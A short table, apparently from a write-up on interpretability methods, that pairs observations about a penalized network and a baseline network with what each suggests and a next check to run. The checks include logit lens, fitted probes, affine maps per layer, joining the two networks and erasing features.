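| The backbone weights are identical | Truncation, if every token runs to full depth | None |
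| Intermediate predictions match on ordinary test data | The same answers are readable at the same depth | Break cues and copy single intermediate results |
| Predictions also match with broken cues and copied results | Truncation is likely for the inputs and layers tested | Join the networks in both directions |
| The logit lens differs, but separately fitted probes agree | A change of format is likely | Fit an affine map at each layer |
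| Layer k matches a later baseline layer | Earlier completion is possible | Probe for every intermediate result |
| A gap survives all five controls, and no baseline layer matches | Restructuring, as far as affine maps can show | Erase or copy features to find what each network uses |
| The networks join through a map trained on labels | The lower layers separate the classes | Train the map on states, with inputs the lower network cannot tell apart |
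| The networks join well only with the penalized one below | The penalized network may be ahead at that layer | Compare it with later baseline layers |
| Erasing a direction changes the lens but not the output | The lens relies on something the later layers don't need | Measure the effect at the exit |
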